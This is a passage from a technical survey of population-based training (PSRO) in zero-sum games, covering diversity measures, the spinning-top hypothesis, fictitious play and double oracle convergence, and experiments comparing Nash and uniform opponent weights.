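Suppose again that the population is rock and paper, and that these are also the only opponents in the table. The copy of rock now scores 0 because its row is already in the gamescape. Scissors has the row (−1, 1) and scores 4.5. A policy that loses to both has the row (−1, −1) and scores 1, so it still gets some credit for losing. Yao and colleagues warn that trying to enlarge the gamescape can encourage a learner to lose on purpose, and suspect that this is why Liu and colleagues switch on the response term only later in training.

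Combining the two measures solves some of these problems. For instance, the response term distinguishes the second rock from scissors. But a policy that loses in an unfamiliar way scores well on both measures.

### Why a larger gamescape can be the worse choice

Yao and colleagues raise a more basic objection to measures built on the gamescape. Researchers usually want a population that can come close to an equilibrium of the full game, which means low population exploitability, but a larger gamescape doesn't guarantee this.

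Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 also has a strong version of each move. A strong move beats the ordinary move of the same type instead of tying with it. Player 1 already has scissors, strong rock and strong paper. Player 2 has found rock and paper, but not scissors. Player 1 can add one of two policies:

| Player 1's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (not in the table) |
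|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Strong scissors is the better policy to add, although a designer who wanted a larger gamescape would choose the half-and-half candidate. Strong scissors has the same row in the table as ordinary scissors, so adding it leaves the gamescape unchanged, whereas the half-and-half candidate's row lies outside the gamescape. With its first three policies, player 1 can guarantee an average of only 1/5 against all three of player 2's moves. Adding strong scissors raises this to 1/3, which lowers population exploitability from 0.40 to 0.33. Adding the half-and-half candidate leaves exploitability at 0.40, because strong rock already does at least as well against every move.

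The difference between ordinary and strong scissors appears only against scissors, which player 2 hasn't found. Any measure that uses only the payoff table will therefore miss this difference, whatever weights it uses.

Yao and colleagues therefore replace the gamescape, which contains the payoffs of all mixtures of the population's policies, with the policy hull, which contains the mixtures themselves. As a result, the hull doesn't depend on which opponents are in the table. In the example, strong scissors is outside the hull because no mixture of the other three policies plays it.

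If one population's hull contains another's, its population exploitability cannot be higher, for the same reason that adding a policy can never raise it.

To measure how far a new policy π is from the hull, they use its action probabilities:

distance = min over π_k in the hull of the average over states of KL(π(s) ‖ π_k(s))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average is over the states that π reaches against a chosen opponent, which in their experiments is the opponent's Nash mixture. Finding the closest mixture exactly would take a separate optimisation, so they sample mixtures from the hull and use the smallest distance found. Apart from sampling noise, this distance is never below the true minimum.

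The theorem guarantees only that a larger hull is never worse, so it may be no better. The half-and-half candidate is also outside player 1's hull, because it sometimes plays ordinary rock, but adding it doesn't reduce population exploitability. The theorem can't rank the two candidates, because neither of the resulting hulls contains the other, so the choice of candidate still depends on payoffs.

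Like a comparison of network outputs, the distance can be large for policies that differ only in moves that never affect the result. Yao and colleagues chose a measure that detects every difference between policies, including some that don't matter.

### How much variety real games require

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if most games needed only a few styles of play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much variety exists at each level of skill. They hypothesised that in games people enjoy, strong policies differ little in style, and so do policies that try to lose. Policies between these extremes can beat one another in many cycles. Plotted with skill as height and variety as width, such a game would look like a spinning top.

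Nash clustering groups the policies with positive Nash weight into a cluster, sets them aside, and repeats on the rest. Using the maximum-entropy Nash mixture each time makes the clusters unique. The number of policies in a cluster measures variety. Earlier clusters are stronger, in the sense that a cluster playing its best mixture provably never loses on average to a later one.

They studied nine games. Eight were small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. For each of these they generated 2,000 players from standard search algorithms:

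- players that looked between 0 and 9 moves ahead, with 50 random seeds for each setting
- similar players that tried to lose
- players that ran 10, 100 or 1,000 random simulations before choosing a move

Each pair played twice, taking turns to go first. After removing players with identical results, Czarnecki and colleagues had an average of about 1,000 players per game. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the results of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

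In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium skill and shrank towards both ends. Some variety remained at the top. In 3-by-3 Go, even the strongest clusters had more than one policy.

Games designed for studying game theory looked different. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as skill increased. An unexploitable Blotto player has to mix over every reordering of a good allocation, so the best play needs the most variety. Kuhn poker, with 64 policies, showed a similar pattern. Much of the research on weights uses small poker games as tests, and results from those games may overstate how much variety a strong population needs in a game like Go.

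They also tested how large a population must be for training to make progress. They started with the k weakest policies and repeatedly replaced the oldest policy with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest policies in almost every experiment. The critical size depended on the game. A single policy was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

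A theorem helps explain the result. If a population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new policy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster, because the cluster's Nash mixture at least ties with every policy in its own cluster and in weaker ones. The population therefore needs to cover the styles at its current level, and it can be smaller near the top, where clusters shrink. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiment, which required a new policy to win only on average.

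Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible, then any pattern of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ policies (rounded down) can be produced by some set of policies. Each policy uses its early moves to signal its identity, then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed list. For tic-tac-toe, n is 5.58, so any pattern among 47 policies is possible. For Go, n is at least 1,000, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. No sensible training method would produce such artificial policies, so the result shows how much variety a game allows but not how much a good population needs.

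The evidence for the spinning-top shape is weaker than nine matching plots suggest. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ deterministic policies, and the shape may depend on which thousand of them the researchers sampled. Czarnecki and colleagues show in an appendix that random payoff tables also produce a spinning top if each policy's skill comes from a bell curve. Most policies then have middling skill, so cycles are most likely to form among those policies. The StarCraft agents are an even less neutral sample, because AlphaStar trained later agents to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues say the result describes AlphaStar's agents more than StarCraft itself.

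In one check that doesn't rely on sampling, they restricted tic-tac-toe to policies that search to a given depth and recalculated the cycle length that the theorem guarantees. That length fell rapidly as the depth increased, which supports the claim that the shape is narrow at the top.

Records of human games give some independent support. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a spinning-top shape in online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape for chess in every year studied, with the most cycles among players rated between about 1300 and 1700. Sample size could affect these results too, because a rating range with more players in the data would tend to have larger clusters.

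## Choosing the opponents each new policy trains against

Every policy that PSRO adds to a population is a best response to the mixture it trained against, so the mixture determines which policies the population can gain next. The three mixtures with the most theory behind them are the Nash mixture of the payoff table, the uniform mixture, and the mixture that is least exploitable in the full game.

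### Nash weights

PSRO with Nash weights and exact best responses is double oracle, which always reaches an equilibrium of the full game in finitely many rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a short proof.

No policy in the payoff table earns more against the opponent's Nash mixture than the player's own mixture does. If both players' new best responses are already in their populations, those responses therefore earn no more than the current mixtures. A best response earns at least as much as any other policy in the full game, so neither player can gain by switching, and the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, at least one population gains a new policy, which can happen only finitely many times because the number of deterministic policies is finite.

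If one player has m deterministic policies, the other has n, and each starts with one, at most m + n − 2 rounds can add a new policy. This limit is too large to be useful in practice, since even small board games have a huge number of deterministic policies.

By a similar argument, if both players' approximate best responses score within ε of the best possible and are already in the populations, exploitability is at most ε. However, training a network twice rarely produces exactly the same policy, so a large PSRO run seldom meets this condition and usually ends when the computing budget runs out.

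### Equal weights and repeated policies

The proof depends on the Nash mixture because no policy in the table can do better against that mixture than the mixture does against itself. Against other mixtures, some policy in the table does do better, so the best response may be a policy that the population already has.

In the three-strategy game of Wang and colleagues, a2 beats both of the other strategies, but training against a uniform mixture can fail to find it. If the population is a1 and a3 with equal weights, a3 earns 1.5 against the mixture and a2 earns only 1.05, so the best response is a3, which is already in the population. If the population keeps only distinct policies, it stays the same, so every later round also returns a3 and training never finds a2.

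Fictitious play avoids this by counting a3 twice, which puts weights of 1/3 on a1 and 2/3 on a3. Against that mixture, a2 earns 1.37 and a3 earns 1, so the next response is a2, and the population then contains the equilibrium. "Weight all equally" can therefore mean counting each distinct policy once or counting repeats, and only the second is fictitious play. A program can implement fictitious play by storing how many times each policy has been the best response.

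Repeats take a lot of compute when each one requires a full training run. Here one repeat was enough, because a2 becomes the best response once a3 has more than 59% of the weight. If the threshold had been 99%, fictitious play would have needed 100 copies of a3 to exceed it, given the single a1.

When a neural network learns the responses, a repeated response usually enters the population as a slightly different policy, so uniform weighting behaves like fictitious play without a separate count of repeats.

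### How fast fictitious play converges

Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges, meaning that the exploitability of the players' average mixtures approaches zero. The proof uses induction, removing one row or column of the payoff matrix at a time. It also implies that in an m-by-n game, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For a 10-by-10 game, this bound halves only when the number of rounds grows 262,144-fold.

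In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate, t^(−1/2), at which halving exploitability takes four times as many rounds. Fictitious play does converge at this rate in rock-paper-scissors. Wang (2025) shows in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that if ties go to the earlier move in the list, it chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After nine rounds, the average mixture has an exploitability of 2/9, or 0.22. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and exploitability has fallen tenfold to 0.022.

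Two results extend Karlin's rate to families of games. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved it in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* for games in which the row player scores only when both players pick the same option, provided a fixed order settles ties. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors with any number of moves, when both players start the same way.

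The conjecture is false in general. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) found a much slower convergence rate in a game where the row player wins by matching the column player's choice among n options. Their example needs an adversary to break each tie in the most harmful way, which left open whether fictitious play converges quickly when ties are broken consistently or never occur.

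Wang's paper answered that question with a 10-by-10 game that has no ties after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play stays within one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel much of the progress made in each.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which exploitability under fictitious play falls only as t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. Each game has (k + 1)² − 5 policies per player. Every best response after the first round is unique, so tie-breaking does not cause the slow rate. They developed the games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

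| Game | Rate | Growth in rounds needed to halve exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | t^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Wang's game, 10 policies | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Matching among 10 options, worst tie-breaking | t^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| Game with k = 8, 76 policies | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |

No single convergence rate of the form t^(−c), with c above zero, therefore holds for all zero-sum games. Researchers don't yet know whether convergence can be as slow in games without ties as in the matching game of the same size, or which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

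One way to speed up fictitious play is to change how much weight each new response receives. Equal weighting gives the newest response a share of 1/(t + 1) after t earlier ones. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) instead chooses this share by optimisation at each step, which gives a convergence rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game.

All of these rates describe the average mixture, which may be much more exploitable than the best mixture of the same policies. In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play has found all three moves by the fifth round, so population exploitability is already zero. In Wang's game, the nine policies that matter have all appeared by about round 3,700, although the exploitability of the average keeps falling slowly forever. A designer who trains with equal weights can avoid most of this slow convergence by computing a Nash mixture at the end. The rates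 are therefore a stronger argument against using equal weights for the final mixture than against using them to choose opponents.

### A game in which no mixture helps

Changing the weights can't always speed up the search. Zhang and Sandholm show this with the bigger-number game, in which two players each choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one. Equal numbers are a tie. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1.

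Suppose M is the largest number that a mixture ever plays. Choosing M + 1 wins 2 points when the opponent plays M and 1 point otherwise. Any number above M + 1 always wins exactly 1 point, so the best response is at most M + 1.

This is true whatever the weights are, so the largest number in the population can rise by at most one per round. Nash weights put all the weight on M, and the best response is M + 1, which wins 2 points. With equal weights on the numbers from 0 to M, M + 1 is still the best response, but it wins only slightly more than 1 point on average. The largest number therefore rises by one per round under both rules.

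Stopping early doesn't give a good approximation either. Until the population contains n − 1, an opponent who plays n − 1 wins at least 1 point every time, so population exploitability stays at 1 or more up to the last step.

One would expect double oracle to take a long time on a game with a million options, so Zhang and Sandholm also show that the rules of such a game can be very compact. Each player chooses the binary digits of a number one at a time, without seeing the other player's. The game's state only has to include who is ahead and whether the final margin could still be exactly one, as it is for 1000 and 0111. The number of states grows in proportion to the number of digits, k, while the number of policies is 2ᵏ. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 policies, and double oracle from a random start takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

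This compact version depends on the players not seeing each other's digits. Zhang and Sandholm also found exponentially slow examples among games whose positions form a tree, as they do in poker, but those require an adversary to break ties. In their zero-sum example, the adversary chooses among tied Nash mixtures as well as tied best responses. The slow path also relies on player 2 repeatedly adding responses that don't improve its payoff. Requiring a minimum improvement before adding a policy would rule out that path, but it wouldn't help in the bigger-number game, where every new response is a large improvement.

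### Best responses with noise

The obstacle in the bigger-number game is that the best response is always just the next number up. *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (Dziwoki and Horčík, 2026) therefore adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing the response.

Their simplest example drops the 2-point bonus, so every larger number is an equally good response to M. If ties are always broken in favor of the smallest number, double oracle again climbs one number at a time. With a suitable amount of noise, the response is equally likely to be any of the larger numbers, which halves the remaining distance to the top on average. They prove that the expected number of rounds is at most 1 + 4 ln n, or about 56 for a million numbers. The original game with the bonus also takes a number of rounds proportional to log n, because enough noise can outweigh the bonus.

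Fictitious play with noise has a more general guarantee. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected number of rounds needed to bring the two players' combined gains below ε is proportional to log(n)/ε², where n is the number of policies available to the player with more. For a million policies and ε = 0.1, a run of about 5,300 rounds succeeds with probability at least one half, and it can be repeated if it fails.

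Exact best responses can't match this. Dziwoki and Horčík cite a 2016 proof by Hazan and Koren that, for any algorithm relying on exact best responses, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The guarantee requires separate noise for every policy, which is impossible when there are too many policies to list. For games with many steps, Dziwoki and Horčík add noise to the rewards instead. This reduced the number of rounds in the compact bigger-number game and in a path-planning game, but did not speed up convergence in games with random payoffs. Policies trained by reinforcement learning already contain accidental errors, which could sometimes have a similar effect, but nothing ensures that they lead towards useful policies.

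### Rules that use only the payoff table

In other games, a good mixture would find the equilibrium quickly, but the payoff table doesn't contain enough information to identify it. Two games with 100 policies each illustrate the problem. In both, the policies are numbered 0 to 98, and a further policy, Z, beats all of them. A numbered policy also beats every lower number. The margins are:

| | Game A | Game B |
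|---|---|---|
| A number against the one just below it | 1 | 1 |
| A number against any lower one | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z against policy 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Z against policy 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Z against every other number | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Policies added before Nash weights reach equilibrium** | **99** | **2** |
| **Policies added before equal weights reach equilibrium** | **2** | **99** |

Training starts from policy 0, and the first response is policy 1 in both games. The Nash mixture then puts all its weight on policy 1. In game A, policy 2 earns 1 against policy 1 and Z earns 0.8, so training adds policy 2 and then continues through the numbered policies in order. With equal weights on policies 0 and 1, policy 2 earns only 0.75, so the best response is Z. In game B, Z is the best response to the Nash mixture, earning 1.1 against policy 1, but with equal weights the next numbered policy always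 scores slightly higher than Z.

After the first response, the payoff table is the same in both games because it records only that policy 1 beats policy 0 by 1. In game A, training finds Z immediately only if the weight on policy 1 is between 0.2 and 0.6; in game B, the weight must be above 2/3. A rule that uses only the table must give the same weights in both games, so it fails to find Z immediately in at least one.

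Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that calculates weights from the payoff table alone, any starting policy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N policies. The result covers Nash weights, uniform weights, projected replicator dynamics and α-Rank, and it holds even with exact best responses.

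They prove it by filling in the game while PSRO runs. Payoffs for policies outside the population don't affect the rule's output, so they can wait to see each mixture before deciding what the next policy will be. They design that policy to meet three conditions:

- it is a best response to the current mixture
- it beats every policy already in the population
- it was not a best response to any earlier mixture

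The third condition keeps the game consistent with PSRO's earlier steps, since PSRO would otherwise have found the new policy sooner. Each condition is a set of linear inequalities in the new policy's payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues show that these have a solution whenever the next step requires a new policy. The last of the N policies beats all the others, so it is the equilibrium, and PSRO can't find it any earlier. When a policy already in the population is a good enough response, Zhang and colleagues let PSRO repeat it. If the rule keeps causing repeats, PSRO stalls, as it did with equal weights on a1 and a3.

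The bigger-number game is slow for every mixture, so it shows that Nash and uniform weights can be slow but not that the choice of weights is the cause. Zhang and colleagues' second theorem shows that the choice of weights can cause the slowness. For any rule based on the table and any odd number S up to N, they construct a game with an equilibrium that uses S policies. In this game, the chosen rule has the same worst-case behaviour as before, while a different rule reaches equilibrium in at most S + 2 rounds. With 100 policies and S = 1, the chosen rule takes at least 99 rounds and the other takes at most three.

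A designer couldn't generally use the faster rule, because Zhang and colleagues construct it for each game from the whole game's payoffs, including those of policies that training has not yet found. Their theorem is a reason to collect some information from outside the payoff table, which is the idea behind their method, Global PSRO.

### How much worst cases say about ordinary games

The first theorem applies to every rule that uses only the table, so it gives no reason to prefer either Nash or uniform weights over the other. It also doesn't estimate how common the bad games are. Each bad game was built to defeat one particular rule, unlike the games that people play or engineers want to solve.

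Zhang and Sandholm say that double oracle tends to converge quickly in practice, often within tens or hundreds of rounds in games far too large to enumerate. It took 30 rounds on the robot-navigation problem it was introduced with. No theory yet explains which features of these games make convergence fast.

Dziwoki and Horčík cite the known result that every two-player zero-sum game has an approximate equilibrium whose number of policies, for a fixed error, grows only with the logarithm of the size of the game. A good mixture therefore doesn't need a huge number of policies, and the worst cases are hard because training takes many steps to reach the ones it needs.

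Real training can resemble the ladder in the bigger-number game. A response that specialises in beating the latest opponent may earn more reward than a generally strong policy, and the next response then specialises in beating that one. But a real learner might also pick up general skills that move it up several steps at once. How often each happens is an empirical question.

### Training against the least exploitable mixture

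Anytime PSRO avoids the first impossibility theorem because its weights depend on opponents outside the payoff table. For each player, it looks for the mixture of the population that loses least to an unrestricted opponent, then computes a response to that mixture and adds it to the opponent's population. The earlier "range of skill" algorithm used the same mixtures, but added an equilibrium strategy for the unrestricted opponent instead of a best response. McAleer and colleagues point out that finding such a strategy is infeasible in a large game, whereas reinforcement learning can approximate a best response.

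The method finds the mixture by regret minimisation. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single policy throughout than by using the weights it actually used. A regret-minimising algorithm adjusts the weights so that average regret per step approaches zero, whatever the opponent does. In the simplest version, called multiplicative weights, each step changes the weights as follows:

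new weight of policy i ∝ old weight × e^(η × payoff of policy i against the current opponent)

Here η sets the size of the step, and the new weights are rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose the population is a1 and a3 in the three-strategy game, with η = 0.1 and an opponent that always plays an exact best response. The weight on a3 starts at 0.5, and the opponent plays a3. Since a1 loses to a3 by 3 and a3 ties, the weight on a3 rises to 0.57, then to 0.65 after another step. The best response is now a2. a3 loses to it by 2 and a1 by only 0.1, so the weight on a3 falls to 0.60 and then 0.55. It keeps oscillating around 0.59, its value in the least exploitable mixture.

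If average regret is low, the average of these mixtures is nearly as hard to exploit as the best one. Let L be the amount that the population's least exploitable mixture loses to a best response. Whatever opponents appeared during the run, some policy in the population would have lost at most L to them on average, so the changing weights lost at most L plus the average regret. Each opponent was a best response to the current mixture, so no other opponent could have done better at any step. The average mixture therefore loses at most L plus the average regret to any opponent.

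Anytime PSRO gradually trains a single opponent instead of running a full best response at every step, and adds that opponent to the population at the end of the round. The weights come from the same practice games as the new policy, so *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) can give Anytime PSRO the same number of games per round as ordinary PSRO.

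If the mixture is exact, its exploitability equals the population exploitability, which can't rise as the population grows. If each player's mixture is only within ε of the best, exploitability can rise by at most ε, or 2ε on the summed scale that McAleer and colleagues use. There is no such limit when the opponent is only partly trained, because the weights may adapt to its mistakes.

### Ties and large cycles

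Like equal weights, the least exploitable mixture can stall the algorithm. When the mixture gives a3 a weight of 29/49, both a2 and a3 are best responses. Adding a3 again would leave the population unchanged, so the next round would produce the same mixture. McAleer and colleagues therefore require the exact version of the algorithm to choose a best response that the population lacks, if there is one.

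In a symmetric zero-sum game, the population's least exploitable mixture always has a best response outside the population until the population contains an equilibrium. Let v be the population exploitability. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of best responses to the least exploitable mixture earns at least v against every policy in the population. If all the best responses were already in the population, this mixture of them would earn at least v against itself. But any mixture earns 0 against itself, so v would be 0 and the population would already contain an equilibrium. The exact version therefore finishes in finitely many rounds, as double oracle does.

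When two responses score the same, training a neural network does not favor the one missing from the population. Near such a tie, Anytime PSRO may therefore relearn a policy that the population already contains. Wang and Wellman attributed the mixture's poor performance as a training target in their experiments to how slowly it changed, but this relearning could also help explain it.

The method can also be slow when every equilibrium uses many policies. One example is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors with 51 moves arranged in a circle, where each move beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. The only equilibrium gives every move a weight of 1/51, so a population of single moves must contain all 51 before its exploitability reaches zero, whatever mixture it trained against. McAleer and colleagues illustrate the problem with six moves, but the claim isn't quite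 right for an even number of moves, because an equal mixture of every second move is also an equilibrium.

### Adding policies that randomise

A neural network can randomize its moves, so a single policy could play all 51 moves with equal probability. Adding that policy would reduce population exploitability to zero in one round. In any game, the best possible addition is an equilibrium strategy of the full game, but finding one is the original problem.

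*Self-Play PSRO* adds a rough approximation instead. It extends Anytime PSRO with a second new policy, and three kinds of training run together within each round:

1. The opponent trains against the player's current mixture, which includes the second new policy.
2. The second new policy trains against the opponent.
3. Regret minimisation adjusts all the weights in the mixture, including the new policy's own.

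At the end of the round, the algorithm adds two policies to each player's population: the response trained against the other player's mixture, as in Anytime PSRO, and the average of the second new policy over the round. A learner that keeps responding to a changing opponent may play in many different ways during training, and the average includes all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner's final version might play only one move, while its average would play all three. To represent the average, the program can save copies of the network during training and draw one at random, or train another network to imitate the whole sequence.

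The extra policy uses methods that can learn from another policy's experience, so it trains on games the opponent is already playing and needs no additional ones. It does need more computation, and training an imitation network takes more memory.

Self-Play PSRO does not guarantee that the average will be close to an equilibrium. In the bigger-number game, the opponent and the new policy could push each other up many numbers within one round, but with exact best responses each number would still need its own response. One longer round would replace many separate rounds without reducing the total work much.

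McAleer and colleagues also identify a drawback of changing a policy while adjusting its weight. Regret minimisation becomes harder when one of the options keeps changing, and when there are more options to weigh. If the extra policy is useless, including it can make the mixture worse. They found that Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, and that its exploitability can rise slightly. Switching to Anytime PSRO after the first few rounds would reduce the problem, but they have no principled way to decide when to switch.

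## Experiments on Nash, uniform and intermediate training weights

Neither theory nor experiments have settled whether Nash or uniform training weights work better. Theoretical results show that each finds the equilibrium quickly in some games where the other is slow. In experiments, the ranking changes with the game, the training budget and the way each new policy learns, and the gap is often smaller than the noise.

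### Early comparisons

Lanctot and colleagues measured overfitting, where a policy learns to beat its training opponents and little else, in laser tag. In this game, agents see only part of a map and score by hitting each other with a light beam. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs, then matched agents from different runs. The new pairs scored 34%, 63% and 72% less than the original pairs on three maps. For agents trained with the parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 6%, 8% and 15%.

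Varied opponents clearly helped, but the test doesn't show how to weight them. In Leduc poker, a minimum weight of γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while γ = 0.1 won most against fixed opponents. All three solvers in these tests enforced a minimum weight, so it's unclear how much the minimum improved on plain Nash weights.

Lanctot and colleagues also ran neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), Heinrich and Silver's method based on equal weights. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first, possibly because of better weights, but NFSP's ended lower. They attribute NFSP's later lead to a more accurate average strategy deep in the game. That advantage is in the strategy NFSP outputs, so it provides little evidence about which training opponents were better.

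In the paper that introduced the gamescape, Balduzzi and colleagues compared Nash and uniform weights in Blotto and a continuous version of it. The two did about equally well, and both did far better than self-play. Blotto may suit uniform weights unusually well because its best play mixes many allocations, so a Nash mixture probably spreads its weight widely too. In the poker experiments of Wang, Ma and Wellman, Nash weights did better when both populations were scored using Nash mixtures.

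### Nash and uniform weights in 13-card Goofspiel

Zhang and colleagues ran PSRO with four solvers on the 13-card version of Goofspiel. Every method had the same number of steps of play, and each new policy trained for 2.4 million steps, so the full budget paid for a little over 60 policies. They scored populations by estimated population exploitability, which keeps the choice of output weights out of the comparison. These are the averages and spreads over four runs (lower is better):

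| Steps (millions) | Nash | Uniform | α-Rank | Projected replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2 | 0.579 ± 0.086 | 0.500 ± 0.048 | 0.459 ± 0.060 | 0.667 ± 0.046 |
| 38.4 | 0.411 ± 0.062 | 0.369 ± 0.003 | 0.292 ± 0.039 | 0.569 ± 0.099 |
| 57.6 | 0.321 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.043 | 0.221 ± 0.037 | 0.531 ± 0.030 |
| 76.8 | 0.284 ± 0.043 | 0.277 ± 0.035 | 0.188 ± 0.004 | 0.498 ± 0.059 |
| 96.0 | 0.251 ± 0.023 | 0.282 ± 0.009 | 0.170 ± 0.023 | 0.479 ± 0.042 |
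| 115.2 | 0.206 ± 0.016 | 0.200 ± 0.044 | 0.162 ± 0.065 | 0.449 ± 0.064 |
| 134.4 | 0.188 ± 0.014 | 0.254 ± 0.026 | 0.190 ± 0.001 | 0.404 ± 0.013 |
| 153.6 | 0.193 ± 0.044 | 0.230 ± 0.001 | 0.178 ± 0.054 | 0.366 ± 0.013 |

Uniform weights lead Nash weights at four of the eight budgets, including the first two, and Nash weights lead at the other four, including the last two.

Zhang and colleagues call the ± figures variances, but they are more likely standard deviations. The paper reports 0.079 ± 0.067 for its own method at one budget, and four non-negative numbers that average 0.079 can't have a variance above 0.025.

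If the figures are standard deviations, the final gap of 0.037 between Nash and uniform has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.11, so four runs are too few to tell which rule finished ahead. The early lead of uniform weights is just as uncertain. The 0.066 lead of Nash weights at 134.4 million steps would pass a conventional significance test on its own, but this is one of the eight budgets tested, and the rise in the uniform estimate just before it must come from estimation error.

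Four runs are enough to detect larger differences. α-Rank beats uniform weights at every budget and Nash weights at all but one. Its lead over Nash is about 0.1 in the middle of the run, well beyond the noise, but almost disappears by the end. Projected replicator dynamics is clearly the worst throughout.

That last result is puzzling because this solver should produce weights between Nash and uniform, depending on its minimum weight, and both Nash and uniform did much better here. In the Leduc comparison of Wang, Ma and Wellman, the same solver slightly outperformed Nash. Zhang and colleagues don't list the minimum weight among their settings, so the poor result may come from how they ran the solver.

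They also tested Anytime PSRO, which trains against an approximation of the least exploitable mixture. Its estimated exploitability fell to 0.223 by 38.4 million steps, compared with 0.411 for Nash weights, but improved little after that and finished at 0.191 ± 0.061. This fits Wang and Wellman's poor results from training against the least exploitable mixture.

### How the training method changes the ranking

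Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other ways of training new policies. One is the method of Yao and colleagues, which adds a bonus for playing differently from the existing population. The other is NeuPL, in which a single network represents every policy, so that what it learns for one can help with the others. The final estimates were:

| Training method | Nash | Uniform | α-Rank | Projected replicator dynamics |
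|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PSRO | 0.193 ± 0.044 | 0.230 ± 0.001 | 0.178 ± 0.054 | 0.366 ± 0.013 |
| With a diversity bonus | 0.211 ± 0.028 | 0.149 ± 0.021 | 0.160 ± 0.006 | 0.309 ± 0.001 |
| With one shared network | 0.142 ± 0.042 | 0.170 ± 0.004 | 0.132 ± 0.041 | 0.334 ± 0.015 |

Uniform weights beat Nash weights at all eight budgets with the diversity bonus, but lost at all eight with the shared network. Every budget uses the same four runs, so each result is weaker evidence than eight separate wins. The final gap is 0.062 with the bonus, with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.11, and is within the noise with the shared network.

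The bonus lowered the final estimate for uniform weights from 0.230 to 0.149 but didn't help Nash weights. This may be because the bonus discourages repeated policies, which are a problem for uniform weights but not for Nash weights. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Trying many mixtures at once

Global PSRO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, doesn't commit to one training mixture. Each round has four steps:

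1. Compute the Nash mixture and draw 15 other mixtures at random from all those possible.
2. Train one network to respond to all 16, with the mixture as part of its input.
3. For each response, estimate what the population exploitability would be after adding it.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained during that estimate.

Its final score in 13-card Goofspiel was 0.046 ± 0.016, about a quarter of the score for Nash weights on the same budget. That improvement is several times larger than any difference between Nash, uniform and α-Rank weights. NeuPL also shares a network between policies but did much worse, so sharing doesn't explain the whole gain.

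On smaller games, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. Performance fell most when they trained only against the Nash mixture, or when they kept all 16 mixtures but chose among the responses at random. Results were also worse when they drew the other 15 mixtures from near the Nash mixture instead of from the whole space of mixtures.

A modest number of random mixtures can be enough because many mixtures have the same best response. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mixture has only one best response, small changes to its weights leave that response unchanged. The possible mixtures therefore divide into regions, each leading to a different new policy. In the three-strategy game with a population of a1 and a3, there are two regions, which meet where a3 has 59% of the weight.

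For some games designed to defeat a solver that uses only the payoff table, they also bound the expected number of policies that their method adds:

expected number ≤ 2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

Here S is the number of policies in the equilibrium, K is the number of mixtures per round, and c is a lower limit on the chance that a random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium policy. The bound assumes exact best responses. With S = 1 and K = 16, the bound is about 4.5 if c is 0.1 but 136 if c is 0.001, so the method can be slow when very few mixtures lead to the missing policies.

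### Averaging with uniform and stopping early

The simplest compromise between the two rules is to average them:

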